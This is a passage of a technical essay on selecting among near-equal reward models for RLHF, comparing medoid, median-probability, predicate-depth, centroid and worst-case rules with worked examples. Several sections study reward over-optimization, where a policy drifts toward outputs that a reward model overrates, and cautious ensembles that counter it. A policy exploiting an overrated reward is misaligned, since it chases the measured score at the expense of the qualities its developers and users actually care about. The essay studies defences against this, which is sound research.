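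Models with near-equal losses can differ in this way. For a policy that tries w, x, y and z equally often, the rewards in the table of five models have a variance of 3.7 under both A and E but 1.25 under C, whose loss lies between theirs. A developer planning to train a policy could measure this variance with little effort before choosing a model.

A developer could also measure the candidates' accuracy on the policy's own outputs. In the experiments, reward models that were accurate on outputs from other language models but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly. This change would make choosing the best-scoring candidate more reliable at the start of training. As training changes the policy's outputs, the developer would have to collect new comparisons and score the candidates again.

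## The case for a central candidate

The best-scoring candidate is the right choice when only the exactly right answer counts, but few uses of a reward model are like that. If an answer can be partly right, it makes sense to pick a candidate close to the others, since any of them may be the right one.

### How the cost of errors determines the best guess

Suppose the true reward of some behaviour is 0 with probability 0.4, 6 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.3. The best single guess depends on how we penalise errors.

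| Guess | Chance of an exact hit | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mode) | 0.4 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| 6 (the median) | 0.3 | 3.6 | 19.2 |
| 4.8 (the mean) | 0 | 3.84 | 17.76 |

Under 0–1 utility the best guess is the mode, the most probable value. If the cost is the absolute error, raising the guess by a small amount h adds h to the error when the truth is lower and takes h off when the truth is higher. Raising the guess therefore pays for as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and the place to stop is the median. If the cost is the squared error, a guess a has an expected cost of

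E(θ − a)² = E(θ − m)² + (m − a)²,

where θ is the unknown reward and m is its mean. The first term doesn't depend on the guess, so the best guess is the mean, even though the true reward in this example is never 4.8.

The same reasoning works for a list of candidates. Let d(i, j) be the cost of deploying candidate i when candidate j is right, and let pⱼ be the probability that j is right. Deploying i then has an expected cost of

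Σⱼ pⱼ d(i, j).

If d is 1 for every mismatch, the best choice is the most probable candidate, as before. If d is a distance, the best choice is the candidate with the smallest probability-weighted distance to the rest, which is the medoid when all candidates are equally probable.

The two rules can disagree only when no candidate has at least half of the probability. If one candidate does, the developer can't lower the expected distance from the truth by switching to another candidate at distance d from it. With probability at least one half, the first candidate is the true one and switching moves the choice d further from the truth. Otherwise, switching brings the choice closer by at most d. In a near-equal set, though, a candidate rarely has a majority of the probability.

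### The medoid of the five reward models

Finding the medoid of models A to E starts with the distance between each pair, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their rewards for w, x, y and z. For example, A and C differ by 5 on x, 0 on y and 2 on z, so the distance between them is 7.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 7 | 13 | 8 | 37 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 20 |
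| C | 7 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| D | 13 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 34 |
| E | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 23 |

C has the smallest total, so it is the medoid, and a policy that maximised C's reward would choose y. A, the best-scoring candidate, has the largest total, mostly because of the 9 it assigns to x. Choosing C instead of A increases the measured loss by 0.003, less than a third of a standard error.

The mean model, which averages the five models' rewards, gives (5, 4.4, 7.0, 5.6) for the four behaviours, so it also leads to y. C's rewards happen to equal the median of the five models' rewards for every behaviour, so no other set of rewards, listed or not, has a smaller total distance.

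A has a smaller expected distance than C only if A is much more probable than the other models. If the other four share the remaining probability equally, A's probability must exceed 0.48.

An extreme value can change which option the mean model favours without changing the medoid. If A gave x a reward of 23 instead of 9, the mean reward for x would be 7.2 and the mean model would favour x. C would still be the medoid, because the change adds the same 14 points to the total distance of every model except A. The medoid also depends on the choice of distance and on summing the distances. Minimising the largest distance instead gives the Chebyshev centre, which suits a more cautious developer.

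### Answers made of many parts

Some answers consist of many yes-or-no parts. For example, the folded shape of an RNA molecule is largely determined by which bases pair with each other. If the best answer is the one expected to have the fewest wrong parts, the quantity to minimize is the sum of each part's probability of being wrong. Each part can therefore be chosen separately, and the best answer has a "yes" for every part where "yes" has a probability above one half. Statisticians call this answer a centroid estimator.

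The centroid can be very improbable. In an invented example, an answer has ten possible parts. The most probable answer includes all ten and has a posterior probability of 10 per cent. Each of the ten answers that include exactly one part has a probability of 8.9 per cent, and the answer that includes none has 1 per cent. Each part therefore has a probability of only 18.9 per cent, so the centroid includes none of them. The centroid is the least probable of the twelve answers, but it gets 1.89 parts wrong on average, while the most probable answer gets 8.11 wrong.

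This trade-off is good for someone who can use an answer with one or two mistakes, but the centroid is the worst guess on the list when every part must be right, as with a password.

A centroid can also break a rule that every valid answer satisfies. If exactly one of three equally likely parts must be present, each has a probability of one third, so the centroid leaves out all three. A developer who needs a valid answer must then find the valid one with the lowest expected loss. The centroid does satisfy a rule that at most one part can be present, because two parts that exclude each other can't both have a probability above one half.

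### The median probability model

Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal Predictive Model Selection*, arrive at a very similar rule for linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of variables. Each possible model includes a different subset of the variables. Averaging the predictions of all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives the lowest expected squared error. Barbieri and Berger ask which model to use when outside constraints allow only one.

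A model's expected squared error is that of the average prediction plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the average. In principle, the best single model is therefore the one nearest to the average, whatever its own probability. The same holds for the five reward models if the developer cares about squared error. C is again the best choice, with a squared distance of 0.32 from the mean model, and B is next at 3.12.

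Finding the nearest model can take a lot of computation when there are many variables, so Barbieri and Berger looked for a shortcut. They define a variable's inclusion probability as the total posterior probability of the models that contain it. The median probability model contains the variables whose inclusion probability is at least one half.

They illustrate the difference with a well-known set of 13 observations and four possible variables. The table shows the seven models with substantial probability. The other nine together have about 0.4 per cent.

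| Variables included | Posterior probability | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.275 | 8.19 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.191 | 0.18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.171 | 1.21 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.160 | 1.71 |
| 1, 4 | 0.108 | 29.73 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.050 | 0.47 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.041 | 20.42 |

The most probable model contains variables 1 and 2. But the models that contain variable 4 have a combined probability of 0.553, while those that contain variable 3 have 0.426. The median probability model therefore contains variables 1, 2 and 4, and is also the nearest to the average. The most probable model is the only one of the four leading models with neither variable 3 nor variable 4, and it predicts worse than the other three.

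Barbieri and Berger prove that the shortcut finds the best single model under fairly strict conditions. In the simplest case, the variables are uncorrelated, the estimated coefficient of a variable is the same in every model that contains it, and the analyst is free to include or leave out any variable. The squared distance from the average then splits into one term per variable:

Σᵢ bᵢ² qᵢ (lᵢ − pᵢ)².

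Here bᵢ is the variable's coefficient, qᵢ is its average squared value in future data, pᵢ is its inclusion probability, and lᵢ is 1 if the model includes it and 0 if not. Each term is smallest when lᵢ is whichever of 0 and 1 is closer to pᵢ, so the model should include a variable if its pᵢ is at least one half. A similar result holds for nested models, where each model adds a variable to the one before, even if the variables are correlated. The shortcut worked on the data with 13 observations, although they met neither set of conditions.

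The posterior probabilities of the models aren't always enough to identify the best one. Suppose one model uses only variable 1, another uses only variable 2, and each has probability one half. A third model uses both variables and has probability zero. Depending on how the variables are correlated, the third model's prediction can be closer to the average prediction than either of the others, which would make it the best single model even though it is certainly false.

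Barbieri and Berger hoped to prove that the most probable model was optimal, but to their surprise they could prove this only for the median probability model. They also ran simulations in which the true relationship was not on the list of models. The median probability model had a lower average error than the most probable model in eight of nine settings, and the same error in the ninth. In one setting with 30 observations, the error was 0.89 for the median probability model, 0.99 for the most probable model, and 0.84 for averaging all the models. These gains are modest, but they come from a case where every candidate is wrong, as is probably true of most lists of reward models.

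### Near-copies on the list

*The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2021) examines the case where several variables carry almost the same information. Suppose three variables are near-copies of each other, and three models with probability 0.3 each include a different one. Each copy then has an inclusion probability of 0.3, so the median probability model leaves out all three, even though the probability that at least one belongs is 0.9. If predictions depend heavily on the information they share, the median probability model predicts poorly.

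Near-copies can also distort the average. If every possible model has the same prior probability, the prior probability of including at least one of ten copies of a variable is 99.9 per cent. A dilution prior corrects this by sharing one variable's worth of prior probability among the copies. But it also lowers each copy's inclusion probability, which makes the median probability model even more likely to drop them all.

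How much this matters depends on the strength of the correlation. Barbieri and colleagues compared the median probability model with the most probable model for two variables, across 6,025 combinations of correlations and sample sizes. The two rules picked the same model in about 97 per cent of cases. The median probability model was better in 2.7 per cent and the most probable model in 0.7 per cent. The median probability model was the best choice in 98 per cent of cases when the correlation was 0.1, but in only 75 per cent when it was 0.9. When either rule failed, it nearly always chose too few variables.

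The median probability model lost almost all its advantage over the most probable model when three variables all had correlations of 0.9 with each other. The median probability model was better in 8.6 per cent of cases and the most probable model in 7.5 per cent. So the case for the central model is weakest when many variables are close substitutes.

A list of trained reward models can have the same problem, since the developer decides how many models each recipe contributes. If the list contained four copies of D instead of one, D's total distance would still be 34, while C's would rise from 18 to 36. D would become the medoid, and a policy that maximised D's reward would choose z, even though the evidence for D had not changed. Giving each copy a quarter of the weight would restore the original result, but the developer would have to know that the models are copies. A developer who wants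 a central candidate should therefore fix the recipes and the number of seeds before looking at the models' rewards.

### Predicate depth

The arguments so far need a measure of distance. For binary classifiers, Gilad-Bachrach and Burges (2013), in *Classifier Selection using the Predicate Depth*, use agreement instead. They take the posterior as given and ask which single classifier to select from it. A weighted vote of all the classifiers would usually be more accurate, but it often isn't in the allowed class. Drawing a classifier at random makes the results hard to reproduce.

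Let g be a classifier drawn from the posterior. The predicate depth of a classifier f is

D(f) = min over inputs x of Pr[g(x) = f(x)].

The depth of a classifier f is the share of the posterior that agrees with f on the input where f has the least support. The classifier with the greatest depth is the predicate median.

The five reward models can serve as classifiers that predict which of two behaviours is better. Models B, C and E all rank y first, z second and x third. At least four of the five models agree with each pairwise comparison in this ranking, so B, C and E have a depth of 0.8 if all five models are equally probable. Only A ranks x above y, and only D ranks z above y, so A and D each have a depth of 0.2. Depth therefore rules out A and D but doesn't distinguish between B, C and E, because it doesn't measure the size of the differences in reward.

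### What depth guarantees

When a classifier with depth D gives a wrong answer, at least a share D of the posterior gives the same wrong answer. The average error of classifiers drawn from the posterior is therefore at least D times the error of f, which gives

error(f) ≤ average error / D(f).

A classifier with a depth of 0.8 has at most 1.25 times the average error, while at a depth of 0.2 the limit is five times the average. Gilad-Bachrach and Burges combine this inequality with a standard bound that estimates the average error from the training data.

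Depth covers every possible input, so the inequality still holds if the mix of inputs changes, for example because a policy has started producing new kinds of output. A low loss on the test data doesn't give this protection. For a near-equal set, the guarantee adds nothing on the tested data, where the candidates' errors are already known to be similar. It is also only relative to the other candidates, so it doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake.

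The guarantee is of little use unless some classifier has a large depth. Gilad-Bachrach and Burges prove that, for linear classifiers with a convex training objective (one shaped like a single bowl), the classifier whose parameters are the posterior mean has a depth of at least 1/e, or about 0.37, however many parameters there are. Its error is therefore at most about 2.7 times the average. Neural networks don't have convex objectives, so the proof doesn't extend to them.

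For linear classifiers, predicate depth is the same as an older statistical measure called Tukey depth. Each classifier can be represented as a point in space. A point's Tukey depth is the smallest share of the distribution that can lie on the same side of a flat boundary as the point. The two measures match because each input to a linear classifier defines such a boundary, with the classifiers that label the input "yes" on one side and those that label it "no" on the other. The deepest point is called the Tukey median, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

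### Stability, and an example against the most probable classifier

A central choice is also harder to overturn. Gilad-Bachrach and Burges measure this with a breakdown point, the amount of posterior probability someone would have to move to make the rule select any classifier they liked. For the predicate median, this is at least (d − p)/2, where d is the median's depth and p is the smallest share of the posterior that supports either answer on any input where the classifiers disagree. For the five reward models, the formula gives a lower bound of (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3. Making A the predicate median would require moving that much, since A's probability would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

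By contrast, if the five models are equally probable, moving even a tiny amount of probability to A makes it the most probable candidate. When the candidates form a continuum, the breakdown point of the most probable one is zero, because raising the density at a single point above all the others makes that point the maximum without changing the probability of any region.

Gilad-Bachrach and Burges also construct a case in which the most probable classifier is probably wrong about every input. The case has 200 numbered inputs and 201 classifiers with equal prior probability. One classifier labels every input 1, and another labels every input 0. Each of the other 199 labels two neighbouring inputs 1 and the rest 0. The only data are a label of 1 for input 1 and a label of 1 for input 3, and labels in the data are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

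The classifier that always outputs 1 fits both observations, so it is the most probable, at 27 per cent. But nearly all the other classifiers label any given input 0. No input has more than a 33 per cent probability of being labelled 1, so the best prediction for every input is 0. The predicate median is the classifier that always outputs 0, which has a posterior probability of only 0.3 per cent.

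The example shows that a posterior's peak can be unrepresentative, but it has little bearing on choosing among near-equal candidates. The classifier that always answers 0 contradicts both observations, so a developer who first removed the candidates that fit the data badly would never have considered it. It is chosen because the prior contains almost 200 classifiers that resemble it. The choice therefore depends on which other candidates are on the list, as it does when the list contains near-copies.

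### Finding the deepest classifier

To estimate a classifier's depth, the developer samples inputs and draws other classifiers from the posterior, finds the share of those classifiers that agree with the original on each input, and takes the lowest share. A developer with a short list of trained models can estimate the depth of each and keep the deepest.

Gilad-Bachrach and Burges give an approximation algorithm for searching a whole class of classifiers. It records the majority answer on each sampled input and the share of sampled classifiers that disagree with it, then sorts the inputs from most to least contested. It then looks for a classifier in the class that matches the majority on every input. If there isn't one, it drops the most contested inputs, using a binary search to find the smallest number it has to drop. The resulting classifier has the greatest possible depth on the sampled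 inputs and classifiers. For linear classifiers, each step of the search is quick, whereas finding the one with the fewest errors is computationally hard in general.

Drawing classifiers from the posterior is the difficult part, and the guarantee requires many of them. By the theorem's formula, estimating agreement to within 0.1 on all of 1,000 inputs, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 500 classifiers. With 25, the margin would be about 0.45, which is too wide to be very useful. A developer with a few dozen reward models can still identify the one that agrees most with the others on the inputs tested, but not how it would compare with all the models the recipe might have produced.

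Sampling inputs also weakens the protection against new kinds of input, because the sample can miss a rare input on which the chosen classifier has little support. To account for this, the theorem excludes a small share δ of the inputs and adds δ to the error limit. If those inputs become common after deployment, the limit no longer applies.

### Averaging over rewards

The argument for the average is especially direct when the candidates are reward functions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers an expert who demonstrates a task in one environment, such as a simulator, and a developer who wants a policy for another environment with different dynamics or extra constraints. The rewards in the feasible set may call for different policies in the new environment, and the best-scoring rule doesn't distinguish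 between these rewards.

Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward in the feasible set and plan with it, which works well if the pick is right. Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. On-average methods give each reward a weight and choose the policy with the smallest weighted average shortfall. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the on-average approach because they consider the best-case approach too optimistic and the worst-case approach hard to compute and potentially too conservative.

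Averaging over many rewards sounds expensive, but it reduces to planning with one. A policy π earns a return of

V(π, r) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a),

where d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. This is linear in the reward: the frequencies depend on the policy and the environment but not on r. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the average shortfall is therefore

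Σᵢ wᵢ [V*(rᵢ) − V(π, rᵢ)] = Σᵢ wᵢ V*(rᵢ) − V(π, r̄),

where V*(rᵢ) is the best return possible under reward rᵢ, and r̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ is the mean reward. The first term on the right is the same for every policy. Minimising the average shortfall thus means maximising the return under the mean reward.

The highest rewards under reward models A to E are 9, 8, 7, 7 and 9, which average 8. A behaviour's average shortfall is therefore 8 minus its mean reward, which gives 1.0 for y, 2.4 for z, 3.0 for w and 3.6 for x. Calculating the shortfall for y directly gives the same answer. y falls short by 2 if A is right, by 3 if D is right and by nothing otherwise, which averages 1.0.

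Adding a constant to one model's rewards for all answers to a prompt doesn't change which answer has the highest mean, although it would change the distances used to find the medoid. Stretching the scale of a model's rewards, however, gives that model more influence on the choice. If A's rewards differed from 5 by ten times as much, x would have a mean of 11.6 and y a mean of 10.6, so A alone would determine the choice.

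The choice between the mean and the medoid depends on how far the developer trusts outlying rewards, such as the 23 that A gives x in the earlier case. If A really has a one-in-five chance of being right, choosing x, as the mean does, is correct because the possible gain is large enough to justify the risk. If the 23 is more likely to be an extrapolation error, equal weights overstate the evidence for it, and the medoid's insensitivity to extreme values is an advantage.

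### Which rewards to average over

The feasible set is unbounded, since doubling all the rewards leaves an expert's best policy unchanged. A developer therefore has to decide which part of it to average over. A common choice gives equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even this equal weighting can make some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration.

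For example, suppose an agent can either stop and collect one reward, or continue, collect a different reward, and then choose between two further actions, each with its own reward. Every reward is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and there is no discounting. Continuing is the best first step about 64 per cent of the time, because it gives the agent the better of two extra rewards. A full policy specifies both the first step and which further action to take, even if the first step is to stop. Each of the two policies that continue has a 32 per cent chance of being optimal, compared with 18 per cent for each of the two that stop.

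Lazzati and Metelli correct this by bounding the value of acting optimally from each state and the amount by which each action falls short of the best one, rather than the rewards themselves. Under these bounds, if the expert always acts optimally, every deterministic policy corresponds to an equal volume of rewards. They prove similar results for two common models of an imperfect expert, who chooses better actions more often but not always.

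The correction removes the bias only in the expert's own environment, and it may not hold in the new one. Lazzati and Metelli treat their prior as a mathematical tool and don't claim that real experts' rewards follow it. The resulting policy has the smallest average shortfall under those weights, but that average doesn't predict how the policy will perform.

With the new weights, the mean reward has a simple formula. For an optimal expert, the rescaled mean reward is 1 for the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. For the two kinds of imperfect expert, an action's mean reward is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it, in one case measured relative to the expert's most likely action. The developer can estimate these quantities directly from demonstrations. If an optimal expert visits 20 states, and the rarest appears in 10 per cent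 of demonstrations, 60 sufficiently long demonstrations are enough to recover the mean reward exactly with 95 per cent confidence.

In the expert's own environment, a policy that is optimal for this mean reward is also optimal for the true one, as long as the assumed model of the expert is correct. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid to see what happens in other environments. The agent could press one of four arrows or stay where it was. In one simulation, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment the arrows were reversed, so pressing right moved the agent left.

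The policy based on the mean reward resembled one that matched, as closely as possible, how often the expert took each action in each state. Both favored repeating the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them. The main difference was that the mean reward weighted all visited states equally, while the matching policy gave more weight to states where the expert spent more time.

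The comparison shows how the method generalises, but it doesn't test the policy against a known true reward, so it can't show whether the expert would approve. Under the mean reward, the agent still gains by pressing right in the cells where the expert pressed right, even though that button now has the opposite effect. This is correct if the expert cared about which buttons to press, but it may be wrong if the expert was trying to reach a particular cell. The feasible set contains both kinds of reward.

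## The case for the most cautious choice

A central candidate is a good choice when the developer cares about the average result across all the possibilities. But training a policy on a reward model moves it towards outputs that get a high reward, and an output can get a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to outputs instead of models.

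A cautious developer therefore asks how bad each behaviour could be. If the true reward r* is one of the candidates r₁ to rₖ, then for every behaviour a,

minᵢ rᵢ(a) ≤ r*(a).

A developer who values each behaviour at its lowest plausible reward may get more than they expected but never less. By contrast, a developer who follows model A expects 9 from x but may get only 2.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

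People use "planning for the worst case" to mean at least three different rules, and each picks a different behaviour in the example of the five reward models.

The pointwise worst case gives each behaviour the lowest reward that any candidate assigns to it. The lowest rewards are 5 for w, 2 for x, 4 for y and 4 for z, so the policy chooses w.

Another rule is to use the single most pessimistic model for every behaviour. That model is D, whose reward averages 4.5 over the four behaviours, while the others average at least 5.5. A policy that maximises D's reward chooses z. This rule is less cautious than it sounds, because a model that is pessimistic on average can still overrate a particular behaviour. D gives z a higher reward than any other model does, and A gives it only 4.

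A behaviour's regret under a given model is the reward of the best available behaviour minus its own reward. Minimax regret picks the behaviour whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

| Behaviour | Regret if A is right | B | C | D | E | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| x | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| z | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

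This rule picks y. It counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so the safe but mediocre w does badly. If E is right, for example, choosing w gives up 4 points.

The pointwise worst case is also stricter than necessary if only one model is right. Suppose a policy chooses y half the time and z the other half. Its average reward is 5.5 under A and D, 6.5 under C and 7 under B and E, so it beats w whichever model is right. The pointwise worst case gives this policy only 4, because it uses D's reward for y and A's reward for z, and A and D can't both be right. The same thing happens when a policy answers many prompts, since the rule can use a different worst model for each prompt.

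### Robust reward learning

In their paper on partial identifiability, Lazzati and Metelli develop minimax regret into a general method for reward learning. They start from the feasible set 𝓡 and a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. Their robust choice is the x that minimises

max over r in 𝓡 of L(r, x).

When the choice is a policy and the loss is its shortfall from the best policy, the most cautious choice is the one given by minimax regret. This method uses the worst case because it assumes no probability distribution over the feasible set, whereas an average such as the reward centroid needs weights.

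The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how much the feedback leaves undetermined, and Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the feedback for the intended use. In the running example, it is 3 if the developer must choose a single behaviour. A policy that chooses y five times out of six and z otherwise reduces the worst expected regret to 2.5, the lowest any policy can achieve. A developer who can tolerate a regret of at most 2 therefore needs more feedback. If the choice must be a single behaviour, feedback that ruled out D would lower the figure to 2, but ruling out A would leave it at 3.

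Making the most cautious choice lets developers accept an ambiguity that does little harm. Skalse and colleagues count an ambiguity as harmless only if every reward in the set leads to the same result. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two rewards. Under one, action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 is worth 0. Under the other, action 1 is worth 1 − Δ and action 2 is worth 1. The best actions differ, so the ambiguity fails the stricter condition, but always taking action 1 loses at most Δ, which few developers would mind if Δ is 0.01.

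Lazzati and Metelli also ran a small simulation of a related problem, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. Their invented user, Alice, values three kinds of object on a road, and her true preference for policy 1 over policy 2 has a strength of 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left a feasible set of rewards in which this strength could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The range also includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred, and a single estimate from an arbitrary reward would not have shown this.

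A developer without more feedback can shrink the feasible set by making stronger assumptions. For example, they could assume that a person demonstrating safe driving drives optimally, rather than nearly optimally. Fewer rewards fit that assumption, so the calculated worst-case loss cannot rise. But if the assumption is false, the true reward may lie outside the set, and the calculation doesn't include the error this causes. Lazzati and Metelli accept this risk when the stronger assumption seems realistic enough.

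### When the cautious reward is certainly false

Sometimes the developer needs a reward function as the output, perhaps because they don't yet know how they will use it. The robust choice is then the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, which is the reward that minimises the largest distance to any member. If the developer chooses only among the five models, the largest distance, based on the previous section, is 7 for C, 9 for B and E, and 13 for A and D. C, the medoid, is therefore also the most central model by this measure.

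Without that restriction, the centre can lie outside the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with three actions and two feasible rewards:

| Reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| r′ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A developer who trusts r takes action 1 and loses 1 if r′ is the true reward, and the reverse mistake loses just as much. Any reward that makes action 3 the unique best choice limits the loss to 0.5. Neither r nor r′ does that, nor does any weighted average of them, because one of the first two actions is always worth at least 0.5. The feedback has therefore already ruled out the robust reward.

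This is reasonable if the aim is to act well without knowing what someone wants, though odd if the aim is to learn what they want. A person who can't find out whether a guest eats meat or fish might serve a vegetarian dish, even though it is nobody's favourite. An auditor should still know that such a reward is a compromise, not an estimate of anyone's preferences.

Lazzati and Metelli show that when the distance between rewards is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, choosing the centre can at best halve the worst error that an arbitrary pick from the set could make. They also find that the benefit can be much larger for planning. Suppose every reward in the feasible set makes policy π₁ optimal, but one of them gives everything the same value. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so a developer who picked it could end up with a policy that earns nothing under the true reward.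 Picking a reward that makes π₁ the only optimal policy would have led to no loss.

### Combining several reward models

A developer can't list every reward function that fits human feedback on a language model, but they can train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of doing this. For prompt q, answer a and k reward models, the formulas are:

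- mean: (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ(q, a)
- worst case: minᵢ Rᵢ(q, a)
- uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance, where the variance is taken across the k rewards.

The last formula penalises disagreement, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the running example, the means for w, x, y and z are 5, 4.4, 7.0 and 5.6, and the variances are 0, 5.84, 2.80 and 1.04. With λ = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 5, 1.5, 5.6 and 5.1, so the policy chooses y. Once λ exceeds about 0.71, the policy chooses w, as it does under the pointwise worst case.

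Coste and colleagues needed to know the true quality of each answer, so they used a reward model with seven billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. This model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained much smaller reward models on those labels, with five of each size that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They optimised a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against either a single small reward model or a combination of five, using best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt or 3,000 steps of PPO.

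With best-of-N and noisy labels, the combinations improved the final true reward by up to about 75 per cent over the average single reward model. The mean showed over-optimization, but neither cautious rule did. A percentage change in reward depends on where the reward's zero is set, so the win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often each combination's answers beat those of policies that used a single reward model when a quarter of the labels were flipped.

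| Reward model size | Method | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-N | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-N | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-N | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With best-of-N, most of the benefit came from using five reward models, and caution added a further 0.4 to 3.6 points. With PPO, caution added 7 or 8 points, and averaging the five smallest reward models was hardly better than using a single model. The standard deviation across the five single-model opponents was about 1 point for best-of-N and 3 to 4 points for PPO. Where figures for both rules are available, the worst-case rule performed much like the uncertainty-weighted rule. Its win rate was 58.3 per cent with the 44-million-parameter models and best-of-N, and 57.9 per cent with the smallest models and PPO.

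Coste and colleagues also tested caution together with the usual safeguard, a KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the original policy, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. Under PPO, caution alone reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. With a KL penalty of weight 0.01, both cautious rules prevented it with no notable loss of quality. Preventing it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which clearly reduced the policy's quality.

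Disagreement among the reward models helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels and PPO, the variance of their rewards rose to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy maximised the mean, but rose by only about 20 per cent when it maximised the uncertainty-weighted reward with λ = 0.1. The policy that maximised the mean moved towards outputs on which the models disagreed, as expected from the argument for caution.

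The five reward models had slightly different validation losses, but these didn't predict which model would lead to over-optimization, so the best-scoring rule couldn't be relied on to avoid it. In one set of runs, the reward model with the highest loss caused no over-optimization, while some with lower losses did.

These were small models even for 2023, and the "true" reward was itself a model. Adding a fifth member to each group improved little on four. The five models in each group also started from the same pretrained model, and no way of combining them can remove an error they all share.

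### Where the penalty comes from

Coste and colleagues presented the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as separate rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single formula. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Instead of a single number, they give each answer a probability distribution p over possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution q, but pays β for every unit of KL divergence between the two. The adversary chooses q to minimise

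E_q[r] + β KL(q ‖ p),

and the minimum is

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This is the cautious reward. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest reward, which gives the pointwise worst case. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

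μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose the five reward models are equally probable and β = 1. For behaviour x, the adversary raises D's weight from 20 to 61 per cent and cuts A's to less than 0.1 per cent. The cautious reward for x is then 3.1, between its mean of 4.4 and its minimum of 2. The cautious rewards for w, y and z are 5, 5.5 and 5.1, so the policy chooses y. If β falls below about 0.63, the policy chooses w instead.

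The variance penalty with the corresponding λ of 0.5 gave x a reward of 1.5, lower than any of the five models gave it. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw in the normal approximation. They still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low reward when β is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate, and they put its relative error at about 71 per cent with five models.

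The same paper also contains an argument against pessimism. A Bayesian derivation, using a standard way of treating reward maximisation as a problem of inference, leads to the formula with both minus signs removed:

β log E_p[exp(r/β)].

Under this version, uncertainty makes an answer more attractive. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a penalty, and the case for one depends on assuming an adversary. That assumption is reasonable for a policy search that exploits overrated outputs, but less so for a developer choosing once between a few behaviours that nobody selected for their high rewards.

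Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the weight of the KL penalty already used in training, so that the developer has one fewer number to tune. They acknowledge that the two have different roles and need not be equal. Their paper contains no experiments, so the default is untested. At the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, the suggested λ would be 50, while the win rates above came from a λ of 0.5.

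### Training a model to be cautious

Caution doesn't have to wait until the reward models are finished. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train one reward model to be cautious from the start of policy training. Their method, called PET, takes an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_ref) + β × (loss on the preference data).

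Here V_r(π) is the average reward that model r gives to policy π, π_r is the best-of-N policy that uses r, and π_ref is a fixed reference policy. The first two terms lower the rewards of the outputs that r would select, relative to those of the reference policy. The last term stops the reward model from becoming so pessimistic that it no longer fits people's comparisons.

For the five reward models in the list, with a reference policy that always chooses w, the difference in value is 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C, 2 for D and 4 for E. C and D tie for the smallest difference, and C has the lower loss, so the rule picks C, which leads to y. In practice PET has far more freedom, because it can lower the reward of one kind of output while leaving others almost unchanged.

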